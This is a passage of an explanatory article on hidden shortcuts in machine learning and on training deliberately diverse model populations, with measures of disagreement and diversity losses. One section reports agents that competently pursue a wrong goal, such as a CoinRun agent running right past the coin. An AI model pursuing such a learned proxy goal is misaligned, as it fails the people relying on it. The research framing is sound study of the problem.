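# Deliberately diverse model populations as a defense against hidden shortcuts

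## Hidden shortcuts and the reasons for training many models

Machine learning systems infer a rule from examples. Developers collect inputs with their correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match. This does not guarantee that the model learns the *intended rule*, which is the rule, concept or goal its designers had in mind. It may instead learn a *shortcut*, a rule that fits the training data equally well but gives wrong answers once conditions change.

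Shortcuts are hard to notice because a model that follows one can pass the ordinary tests. One proposed defense is to train a population of models and deliberately make them differ. Each model is a *candidate*, a guess at the intended rule. With enough variety, some candidate may follow the intended rule, or the candidates' disagreements may reveal that a shortcut exists. Some researchers create this variety by adding a term to the training objective that rewards models for disagreeing with each other. Others use quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation. Its algorithms, such as MAP-Elites, collect many solutions that behave differently, each as good as possible of its kind.

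### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that later papers reuse. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A neural network can reach a low error on these photographs by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel". This shortcut relies on the landscape instead of the intended feature, the animal's shape, so the network fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

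*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule. Within it are the rules that fit the training examples, and within those are the rules that also do well on new examples from the same source. This innermost set includes both the intended rule and the shortcuts, which give different answers only on data from other sources. In a toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons, which were smaller, were in the other two corners. The network could therefore succeed by judging shape, counting white pixels or judging location. It learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

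Developers usually check a model on examples that they set aside at random before training. Those examples contain the same coincidences as the rest, so all three rules pass. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

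Tests under new conditions can also miss a shortcut if they report only an average. Models that score higher on familiar data often score higher on unfamiliar data too, and researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes much of this pattern to pooling unlike test examples, and identifies coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks where the pattern does not hold.

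### Underspecification and the near-optimal set

*Underspecification* is the condition in which several different rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified it as a key reason why models that test well behave badly in use. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write the set of near-optimal rules as

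F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

where F contains every rule the model could represent, L(f) is the average error of rule f on data like the training data, and ε is a small tolerance. If L is the share of wrong answers, any two members of the set disagree on at most 2ε of such data, since at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. With a tolerance of 1%, that is 2% of inputs. On other data no such limit applies. The animal rule and the landscape rule can agree on every training photograph and disagree on every cow at the beach.

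Training error alone gives an algorithm no basis for choosing the intended rule over the others in this set. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut predicts the training labels *better* than the intended rule does. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A mark may reflect something the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier that ignores the marks makes more errors on the training data. The intended rule then lies outside the near-optimal set, and a population of models that all fit the training data closely will not contain it. The case for diverse populations therefore applies to underspecified problems, where a good rule fits the training data closely but training selects another.

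### Complete and incomplete correlation

A spurious correlation is *complete* when the shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training example, so the labels cannot be used to distinguish them. If the training set includes any cow off the grass, the correlation between cows and grass is incomplete. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) considers grass that appears in 80% of cow pictures and argues that the remaining 20% are enough to show that grass is not "cow".

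Reweighting uses such exceptions by counting errors on rare examples more heavily. If the shortcut errs on m training examples and each error has weight w, its total penalty is w × m. The developer can raise this penalty at will by increasing w, while a rule that gets the exceptions right incurs no penalty. But if the correlation is complete, m is zero, so the penalty is zero for every w.

In the Waterbirds benchmark, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the type of bird usually, but not always, matches the background. About 5% of the training images (240 of 4,795) break the pattern, according to the group sizes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The same paper proposes retraining only the last layer of a network on a small set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. When *Is Last Layer Re-Training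 Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested this method, accuracy on waterbirds with a land background rose from 72.86% to 92.55%, though its authors doubted that the network had dropped every unwanted feature.

Other forms of reweighting do about as well. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares methods by *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. On Waterbirds, plain reweighting by group reaches 87.6%. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reaches 91.4%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a preliminary model got wrong, reaches 86.7%.

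None of these methods works without training examples that break the shortcut. If the preliminary model in Just Train Twice follows a complete shortcut, it makes no training errors, so there are no misclassified examples to give extra weight. Lee and colleagues found that existing robustness methods fail as underspecification becomes more severe. They also point out that the label of a single cow in the desert would be enough to decide between the two rules.

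More data from the same source do not supply it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error that remains. The idea behind it is that two rules can agree on everything the data source can produce but differ on a share d of deliberate changes to the input. Any rule a learner returns must then differ from at least one of the two on d/2 or more of those changes, because otherwise the two would differ from each other on less than d. The bound does not shrink as the sample grows. In an experiment with images of three digits, the researchers made the color of the ink follow the size of the digit. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit, however, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based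 labels in 26% of cases, exactly as often as labels based on ink color did.

Language models show the same behavior. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model fine-tuned to separate code from prose, using training data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. The model sorted by language when it was tested on Spanish prose and English code.

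### Shortcut objectives in agents

A classifier that relies on a shortcut feature gives wrong labels, while an agent (a system that takes a series of actions to earn reward) can learn a shortcut objective and competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a version of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

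*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how such behavior differs from a loss of skill. An agent trained with a correct reward learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent moved through the obstacles as skillfully as before but followed the new partner and incurred repeated penalties.

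Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations have similar problems. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot control model on data in which each of two instructions was paired with its own camera position. When they gave one instruction with the other's camera position, the robot acted on the camera position and ignored the instruction. They also tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate sources. Told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers attribute this to low variety within each part of the collection and little overlap between parts, which allow a model to infer the task from the look of the scene.

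### Simplicity bias and new random seeds

When several rules fit the data, training favors some over others. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn the easiest predictive feature and neglect the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature.

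In one of their experiments, each image joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired the digit zero with cars and the other paired the digit one with trucks, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four standard network architectures, and all of them classified perfectly using only the digit. Randomizing the photographs left their outputs almost unchanged, while randomizing the digits scrambled them. The photographs were learnable too, since a network that could use only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

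Networks can rely on simple features even when this lowers their accuracy. In experiments on synthetic data, a simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and complex features each allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of test examples wrong. The usual explanation is that each training example changes a network's weights only to the extent that the network classifies it wrongly or with low confidence. An easy feature removes most of that error early in training, which leaves little pressure to learn anything else.

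*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the same tendency in terms of data compression. In this view, learning favors the rule with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on the data. If the shortcut takes K fewer bits to state than the intended rule but needs c more bits of correction per example, the intended rule has the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds K/c. With K at 1,000 bits and c at 0.1, that takes more than 10,000 examples. If the correlation is complete, c is zero, and no amount of data reverses the preference for the shortcut. The paper also describes the opposite danger, in which a large dataset favors learning complicated but unreliable cues from the environment, so a shortcut need not be simple.

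An obvious remedy is to train again with a new random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the examples but not the data or the relative difficulty of the features. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested this on collages of four image blocks, each of which predicted the label during training. They trained 32 models with different seeds and measured how well the best of them could classify from each block alone, where random guessing scores 50%. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network for each block on data in which only that block carried information.

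| Accuracy (%) | MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predictive in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Best of 32 seeds, all blocks predictive | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |

Five repetitions of the experiment gave nearly identical results. Dropout and three other standard regularization techniques left accuracy on the three neglected blocks below 55%. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had already reported that ensembles of independently trained models still rely only on the simplest feature in their datasets, so a vote among such models repeats the shortcut.

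### The argument for a diverse population

The case for training models to differ rests on six premises:

1. The data leave several rules open, and these rules give different answers under the conditions of use.
2. Ordinary training keeps finding the same easy rule, however often the developer repeats it.
3. A diversity objective, which rewards the members of a population for differing, reaches other rules that also fit the data.
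4. The intended rule is among them.
5. The developer can recognize it, or at least can tell it from the shortcut.
6. The cost of training, storing and examining the population is bearable.

Premise 1 is true by definition under a complete correlation, and there is good evidence that milder forms of underspecification are common. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on held-out data, but in every one of these applications they diverged on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary evaluation leaves out. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) reports a search for accurate models with new interpretations on the breast cancer dataset METABRIC. The search found three models that ten ordinary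 training runs had missed, and their important genes did not overlap at all with those from the ordinary runs.

The METABRIC result also supports premise 2, since ten repetitions missed what a directed search found. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) supports it too. It reports that texture-recognition networks settle on a few coarse, low-frequency patterns, although the many fine-grained ones predict the label better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a proof that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, prioritizes a spurious feature in a simplified setting.

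Still, premise 2 has exceptions. D'Amour and colleagues found that models identical except for their seed can rely on different shortcuts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) holds that networks learn the simplest features first and do not later switch to others, but it also calls ensembles with random seeds "a surprisingly strong baseline". These findings are probably compatible with the collage experiment. When one feature is far easier to learn than the rest, as MNIST digits are, every seed leads to it. When several features are about equally easy, chance can determine which one a network learns, so retraining with new seeds yields some variety, though that variety may consist entirely of shortcuts.

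Whether premises 3 to 6 hold depends on the method and the task. Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because a population can learn many different rules and still miss the one that matters. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced one of the disagreement losses, is based on the intuition that the best rule may be among the few simplest. If the best rule is much more complex, a small population will probably not find it.

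The number of premises a developer needs depends on the purpose of the population. One purpose is to find a model free of the shortcut. Teney and colleagues pursue this by training a collection of models, choosing one, and using it alone. All six premises must then hold, and premise 5 requires information from outside the training data, such as a few labeled examples from the new conditions.

The other purpose is to expose the shortcut by learning that the training data permit conflicting answers, and on which inputs. This requires only two candidates that fit the training data and disagree on *target data*, which are unlabeled examples from the conditions of use. Neither candidate has to follow the intended rule. If one relies on grass and the other on the color of the sky, and they disagree about a picture of a cow on a beach, the developer still learns that the picture is worth labeling.

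Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this into a procedure for working out what a network responds to. It repeatedly changes the input in a way on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree, observes how the network reacts, and discards the explanations that were wrong. After an average of 13.6 changes per image, no permitted change could separate the remaining candidates. Their agreement guarantees a correct result only if the true explanation was in the pool from the start. In a test where the network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the candidates could agree and all be wrong, and twenty random checks refuted 69% of the resulting certificates.

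## What counts as difference between two models, and how to measure it

A diversity objective needs a definition of difference, and researchers use "diverse" in at least four senses. Two models may have different weights, rely on different features of the input, give different predictions, or make different mistakes. To expose a shortcut, a population needs members that rely on different features and therefore answer differently on some target data. The other kinds of difference are easier to produce or count, but models can have them while relying on the same features.

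### Weights, features, predictions and mistakes

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of them compute the same function. The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights, W₁, and the result by another, W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the new weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same output for every input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, mapped all the weight settings that solve a task in such networks. The freedom is so large that they could arrange the network's internal activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its answers on the task. It shrinks when the network must tolerate noise in its weights, but neither tolerance to noisy inputs nor low error on new examples reduces it. Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. *Functional Similarity Metric for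 Neural Networks* (2026) shows two networks that learned the same elliptical boundary with about 99% accuracy, although the lines drawn by their individual neurons did not match.

Pushing the weights of two models apart can therefore produce two models that compute the same function, which is why Teney and colleagues reject weight distance as a diversity measure. Comparing internal activations is only partly better. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends one such comparison, centered kernel alignment, because networks with different activations may agree on the training set and still disagree on new inputs. But the work of Braun and colleagues shows that such networks can also compute the same function. In that case they respond identically to every change in the input, so they rely on the same features even if they store them differently.

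Models that rely on different features make different predictions only on inputs where those features conflict. When a spurious correlation is complete, the training data contain no such inputs.

Whether different predictions mean different mistakes depends on the number of classes. With two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong, but with more classes both can be wrong. For example, one model may label a cow on a beach "camel" while another labels it "horse". Error consistency, a common measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, counts this as agreement because it records only whether each answer was right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a similarity measure should count different wrong answers as a disagreement. The better choice depends on the use. A developer can treat conflicting wrong answers as a sign of error,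 but a vote between the two models cannot produce the correct answer because neither model gave it.

### Disagreement rate

The most direct measure is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. For a population of M models f₁, …, f_M and N inputs, *SQUAD* (2026) averages this share over all pairs:

disagreement = average over pairs i < j of (1/N) × (number of inputs x with f_i(x) ≠ f_j(x))

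It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on target data. It also needs no access to the inside of the models.

One weakness of the disagreement rate, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out, is that its possible range depends on the models' accuracy. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, their disagreement must lie between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Two accurate models can therefore disagree on far fewer inputs than two poor ones can. Normalized versions of the measure correct for this by expressing the observed value relative to its possible range.

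Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found how misleading uncorrected scores can be. One of the measures in that study, the share of questions that two models do not both get right, is an intuitive sign of diversity. Across all trios drawn from 30 language models on a multiple-choice benchmark, it had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the trio's average error rate. It was measuring almost nothing but how bad the models were. An exact identity helps to separate the two:

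average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share exactly one gets wrong

If the average error rate stays the same, two models that split on more questions (one right, one wrong) share fewer mistakes. For example, at an average error rate of 20%, two models that split on 10% of questions are both wrong on 15%, while two that split on 30% are both wrong on only 5%.

Average disagreement between pairs of models also doesn't show how often the whole group agrees. Suppose three models choose among three classes. They might split two against one on every input, or give three different answers on two thirds of the inputs and agree on the rest. The average pairwise disagreement rate is 67% in both cases. But in the second case, there is no disagreement to warn of an error on a third of the inputs, where all three models may be wrong.

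### A worked example with birds and backgrounds

Disagreement also doesn't reflect *why* two models differ. Suppose there are 100 target images, 25 each of waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. The bird classifier follows the intended rule and is right on all 100. The background classifier answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water and "landbird" otherwise. The two disagree on the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water, which make up 50% of the images.

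Now compare the bird classifier with its exact inverse, which answers "landbird" for every waterbird and "waterbird" for every landbird. These two disagree on all 100 images. By the disagreement rate they are twice as diverse as the first pair, yet both depend on the bird alone. Lee and colleagues use this kind of inverse to argue against rewarding disagreement as such. They train models to give statistically independent predictions instead, by minimizing the mutual information between each pair on target data:

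I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of images on which the first model answers a and the second answers b, p(a) is the share on which the first model answers a, and p(b) is the share on which the second answers b. The sum runs over all pairs of answers. The result measures how much you can learn about one model's answer from the other's, and it is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

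For the bird and background classifiers, each of the four combinations of answers occurs on 25% of the images, and each individual answer on 50%. Every term contains log₂(0.25 / 0.25), which is zero, so the pair shares zero bits. For the bird classifier and its inverse, only two combinations occur, each on 50% of the images. The sum is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or one bit. Either model's answer therefore determines the other's, as it would if the second model were a copy of the first.

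| Model compared with the bird classifier | Disagreement | Mutual information | Average number of distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 0% | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| Background classifier | 50% | 0 bits | 1.5 |
| Exact inverse | 100% | 1 bit | 2.0 |
| Always "waterbird" | 50% | 0 bits | 1.5 |

Maximizing disagreement and maximizing independence therefore lead to different models. Suppose the first candidate has learned the background shortcut. The second candidate that disagrees with it most is its inverse, which predicts "landbird" whenever the background is water. That model is right on the 50 images where bird and background conflict and wrong on the 50 where they match, so it is no more accurate than the shortcut. The bird classifier disagrees with the shortcut on only half the images, so an objective that rewards disagreement on every target image will score it lower than the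 inverse, while an objective that rewards independence will give it the best possible score.

Many other models get that score too. The model in the last row of the table ignores the image, and all three measures rate it the same as the background classifier. A network could fit the training labels and still behave this way on target data. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional second penalty, which grows as the share of target images a model assigns to each class moves away from an expected share, such as the one in the training data. This penalty rules out constant answers, but a model that labeled target images by coin flip would still pass.

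The zero in the second row also depends on the four groups being equal in size. The *mix rate* is the share of target data on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, and here it is 50%. If they disagreed on only 10 of the 100 images, five in each mismatched group, the bird and background classifiers would share about 0.53 bits. A penalty on mutual information would then push a population away from the pair it is supposed to find. At a mix rate of 100%, the intended rule is the inverse of the shortcut on target data, so maximal disagreement becomes the right aim.

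### Alignment of input gradients

Both measures so far compare answers on a chosen set of inputs. Teney and colleagues instead compare what the answers are sensitive to. The input gradient of a classifier is the list of rates at which its score changes as each part of the input changes. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂, the similarity at a point h is the dot product

δ(h) = ∇g₁*(h) · ∇g₂*(h)

where g* is the score of whichever class the classifier ranks highest. Training adds the sum of δ over all pairs of models and all training points to the usual loss, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength.

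The reason for using gradients is a first-order approximation. Near a training point h₀, a classifier's score is roughly

g(h) ≈ g(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g*(h₀)

All the models fit the training labels, so the first term is about the same for each. The second term differs if the gradients differ, and it grows with distance from the training point. Suppose h has two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background. If the bird classifier has gradient (1, 0) and the background classifier has gradient (0, 1), their dot product is zero. Changing the background by one unit doesn't affect the bird classifier's score but changes the background classifier's score by one. The two models therefore agree at the training point and diverge as the background changes. Developers want to find this behavior, and the measure detects it without target data.

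The measure also correctly counts a classifier and its inverse as fully alike, because swapping the two output scores leaves the highest score, and so its gradient, unchanged.

The weaknesses come from the approximation, which holds only near the training points, and a cow on a beach may be far from all of them. The dot product also falls when gradients shrink without changing direction, so two nearly flat classifiers look diverse. In addition, h is often the output of a shared feature extractor, a network that turns the image into a list of numbers. Sharing it saves computation, but the gradients are then taken with respect to those numbers, so if the extractor has discarded the bird's shape, comparing gradients cannot recover it.

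### Counting distinct answers

For larger populations, a simple alternative is to count how many different answers the members give to one input. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use this count together with a smooth version, the Predictive Diversity Score:

PDS(x) = (1/C) × Σ_c max_m p_c^m(x)

C is the number of classes and p_c^m(x) is the probability that model m gives to class c. For each class, the score takes the highest probability that any member assigns to it. If every member puts all its probability on one class, the sum equals the number of distinct answers. (The scores in the paper's results run from about 1 to 5, which matches the sum without the factor 1/C.)

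The smooth version reflects differences in confidence that the plain count misses. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, both choose the first class and the count is 1. The smooth version adds the highest probability that either model gives each class, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. If the second model instead gave 0.1 and 0.9, the sum would be 1.8.

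Neither number measures whether the answers are correct. Rubinstein and colleagues trained sets of five models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Models that differed only in their random seed gave an average of 1.09 distinct answers per slightly corrupted photograph. One set trained with the paper's own method gave 5.00, the maximum. This set was the best of those tested at telling the corrupted photographs from ordinary ones, but its accuracy on the ordinary ones was 1.0%.

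A count also treats any two distinct answers as equally different. The Vendi Score accounts for how similar the answers are and gives an effective number of distinct ones. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), sixteen language models describing psychotherapy cases produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct descriptions. Quality-diversity search uses a grid of behaviors. Coverage is the number of cells the solutions fill, and the QD-score is the total quality of the solutions in those cells.

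### Spread and the error of an average

The best-known argument that diversity is useful concerns averages. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered models that predict a number and an ensemble that outputs their mean. If y is the true value, q_i the prediction of member i and q̄ the mean prediction, then on every input

(q̄ − y)² = average of (q_i − y)² − average of (q_i − q̄)²

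When an ensemble predicts the mean of its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance of their predictions from that mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 9 and 12. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The predictions have a mean of 10.5 and a spread of 2.25, so the ensemble's squared error is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25.

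A change in spread usually changes the average member error too, so greater spread lowers the ensemble's error only when the average member error rises by less than the spread does. If the two models' predictions move apart to 8 and 14, the spread rises by 6.75, from 2.25 to 9, but the average member error rises by 7.5, from 2.5 to 10. The ensemble's error therefore rises from 0.25 to 1.

The bird example shows the same thing. If "waterbird" is scored as 1 and "landbird" as 0, averaging the bird classifier with the background classifier gives an average member error of 0.25, a spread of 0.125 and an ensemble error of 0.125. Replacing the background classifier with the inverse of the bird classifier doubles all three. The bird classifier alone has an error of zero. The decomposition is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to find the intended rule, because it measures what averaging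 gains and not whether a good candidate exists.

The spread is still useful as a warning because it requires no labels. The ensemble's error cannot be negative, so the average member error must be at least as large as the spread. Wherever the spread is large, some members are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label. They trained five networks on a simple square wave and repeatedly added to the training set the input with the largest spread among 800 random ones. The ensemble learned significantly better than it did with randomly chosen examples. They also note that a small spread does not guarantee a small error. If the models predict 13 and 15 when the truth is 10, the spread is 1 while the ensemble's error is 16.

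Researchers often cite the decomposition as the reason why ensembles work in general. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, stress that this form holds only for squared error and a simple or weighted mean. They derive counterparts for several other losses. For plain right-or-wrong scoring, however, the effect of diversity depends on the labels. A derivation in Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026), in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, makes this visible for majority votes between two classes:

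error of the vote = average member error − good disagreement + bad disagreement

Members that dissent from the majority vote contribute to good disagreement when the vote is right and to bad disagreement when it is wrong. Each is measured as the share of members that dissent, averaged over all inputs. If five models vote three to two for the correct answer, the average member error is 0.4, the good disagreement is 0.4 and the vote's error is 0. If they vote three to two for the wrong answer, the average member error is 0.6, the bad disagreement is 0.4 and the vote's error is 1. Without labels, the two cases look identical. In every one of Kim's trios, another member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest member got wrong, yet the majority vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of trios on the same benchmark.

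Trading individual accuracy for diversity often makes ensembles of modern networks worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles with objectives that encouraged or discouraged diversity to varying degrees. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, whose members lost more accuracy than the added diversity made up for. Large networks are already correct and confident on most inputs, so they can differ there only if some of their predictions get worse.

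The result from Abe and colleagues is strong evidence against forcing diversity where the correct answer is known, but it is less relevant to hidden shortcuts because they applied the diversity term to the labeled training data. When the task is underspecified, models can disagree on target data without losing any training accuracy.

Training that optimizes the ensemble's error directly can also inflate the spread. In the first example above, subtracting 5 from one prediction and adding 5 to the other gives 4 and 17. The mean is still 10.5 and the ensemble's error is still 0.25, but the spread rises from 2.25 to 42.25, even though the models have learned nothing new. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that jointly trained networks inflate their apparent diversity in this way and generally do worse on new data than networks trained separately.

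### When the training loss does not track disagreement

Developers cannot train directly for disagreement, because whether two answers differ is a yes-or-no matter and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth stand-in, called a *surrogate loss*. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies surrogates for the rate at which a model disagrees with a reference model on target data, minus the rate at which it departs from given answers on training data. The paper proves that two published surrogates, one by Rosenfeld and Garg and one by Ginsberg and colleagues, are *inconsistent* when there are more than two classes. This means that even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimizing the surrogate may not maximize the difference between the two rates.

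The failure occurs on inputs that appear in both training and target data. Take ten classes and a kind of input on which the training label and the reference model's answer are the same class, y. Let the disagreement term count twice as much there as the training term. Disagreeing then gains more than it loses, so the ideal model picks another class. The loss of Ginsberg and colleagues, however, is

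−(1/9) × Σ log p_c, summed over the nine classes other than y

which is lowest when the probability is spread evenly over those nine. Combined with the usual training loss, −log p_y, the optimum gives y a probability of one third and each of the others about 7%. Class y still ranks first, so the model agrees with the reference after all.

Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement loss with

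−log(1 − p_y)

which lowers the probability of y without prescribing where the rest should go. They state a proof that this version, paired with the usual training loss, is consistent for any number of classes. The same example suggests that the guarantee needs a further condition. The new loss also gives y one third and leaves two thirds to be divided freely. If that share goes to a single class, the model disagrees as intended. If it happens to spread evenly over nine, the loss is just as low and the model still agrees.

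The replacement seems to help in practice. On image benchmarks, it found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and changed conditions. It also improved the detection of harmful changes in heart disease data with five severity levels when only ten target samples were available. The area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.908, compared with 0.821 for the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues.

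The problem disappears in two-class tasks such as Waterbirds, because there is only one other class to choose and all three losses are equivalent. The proof covers two losses but not the one in *Agree to Disagree*, which Marchant and colleagues note also has no consistency guarantee.

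## Training models to disagree

Most methods that train models to differ minimize a sum of the same form. For M models f₁, …, f_M it is

total loss = Σ_i L(f_i) + λ × Σ_{i<j} A(f_i, f_j)

where L(f_i) is the loss of model i on the labeled training data, A(f_i, f_j) is a penalty that grows as models i and j become more alike, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The training losses keep every model among the rules that fit the labels, and the penalty spreads the models out within that set. With λ at zero, the formula describes M ordinary training runs, which may all find the same shortcut. If λ is too large, differing lowers the total more than fitting the labels does, and the models start to get training examples wrong.

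The methods differ mainly in what they compare between models and on which images. Penalizing models for giving the same answers on the training images conflicts with the training loss, which pushes every model toward the labeled answer. A method can avoid this conflict by comparing something other than answers, or by comparing answers on other images.

### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney and colleagues compare input gradients at the training points, using the dot product described earlier as the penalty A. A small linear example shows why this can separate models without costing training accuracy. Let each image have two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background, with +1 for water and −1 for land. If the correlation is complete, the training data contain only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear classifier computes the score

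w₁ × bird + w₂ × background

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. Every classifier whose two weights add up to 1 gives the training waterbirds a score of 1 and the training landbirds a score of −1, so all of them have the same training loss. The gradient of the score is (w₁, w₂), so two background classifiers with weights (0, 1) have a dot product of 1. If one of them becomes the bird classifier, the dot product falls to 0, as in the earlier example, and the training loss stays the same.

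The penalty can fall below zero, however. The weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also fit the training data, and their dot product is −4. For a waterbird on land, the point (1, −1), these classifiers score 3 and −3, so they give the same answers as the pure bird and background classifiers. But if λ is too high, the differences between the models will probably keep growing.

Teney and colleagues train all the models at once, as small classifiers on top of an optional shared feature extractor. They start each classifier from different random weights, because identical classifiers would receive identical updates and stay identical. The method needs no information beyond the labeled training data until someone has to choose among the finished models.

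Two assumptions take the place of target data. One is that ordinary training finds the simplest rule, so a set of models forced away from that rule must include some that use more complex rules. The other is that different rules respond to different directions in the input. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* that gradient methods may be at a disadvantage when two features occupy the same part of the image. For example, the color and outline of a drawn heart depend on the same pixels.

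### Independent heads on target data

Without target data, a method has no basis for choosing differences between models that matter in use. Two models might disagree only on images that no camera will ever take. Lee and colleagues narrow the search by treating two models as the same if they give the same answers on every image in an unlabeled target dataset.

Their method, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), trains one network with a shared backbone and several heads. The backbone turns an image into a list of features, and each head turns those features into its own answer. Most of their experiments use two heads. At each training step, the network processes a batch of labeled training images and a batch of unlabeled target images, and the algorithm lowers the sum

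Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ × Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ × Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p)

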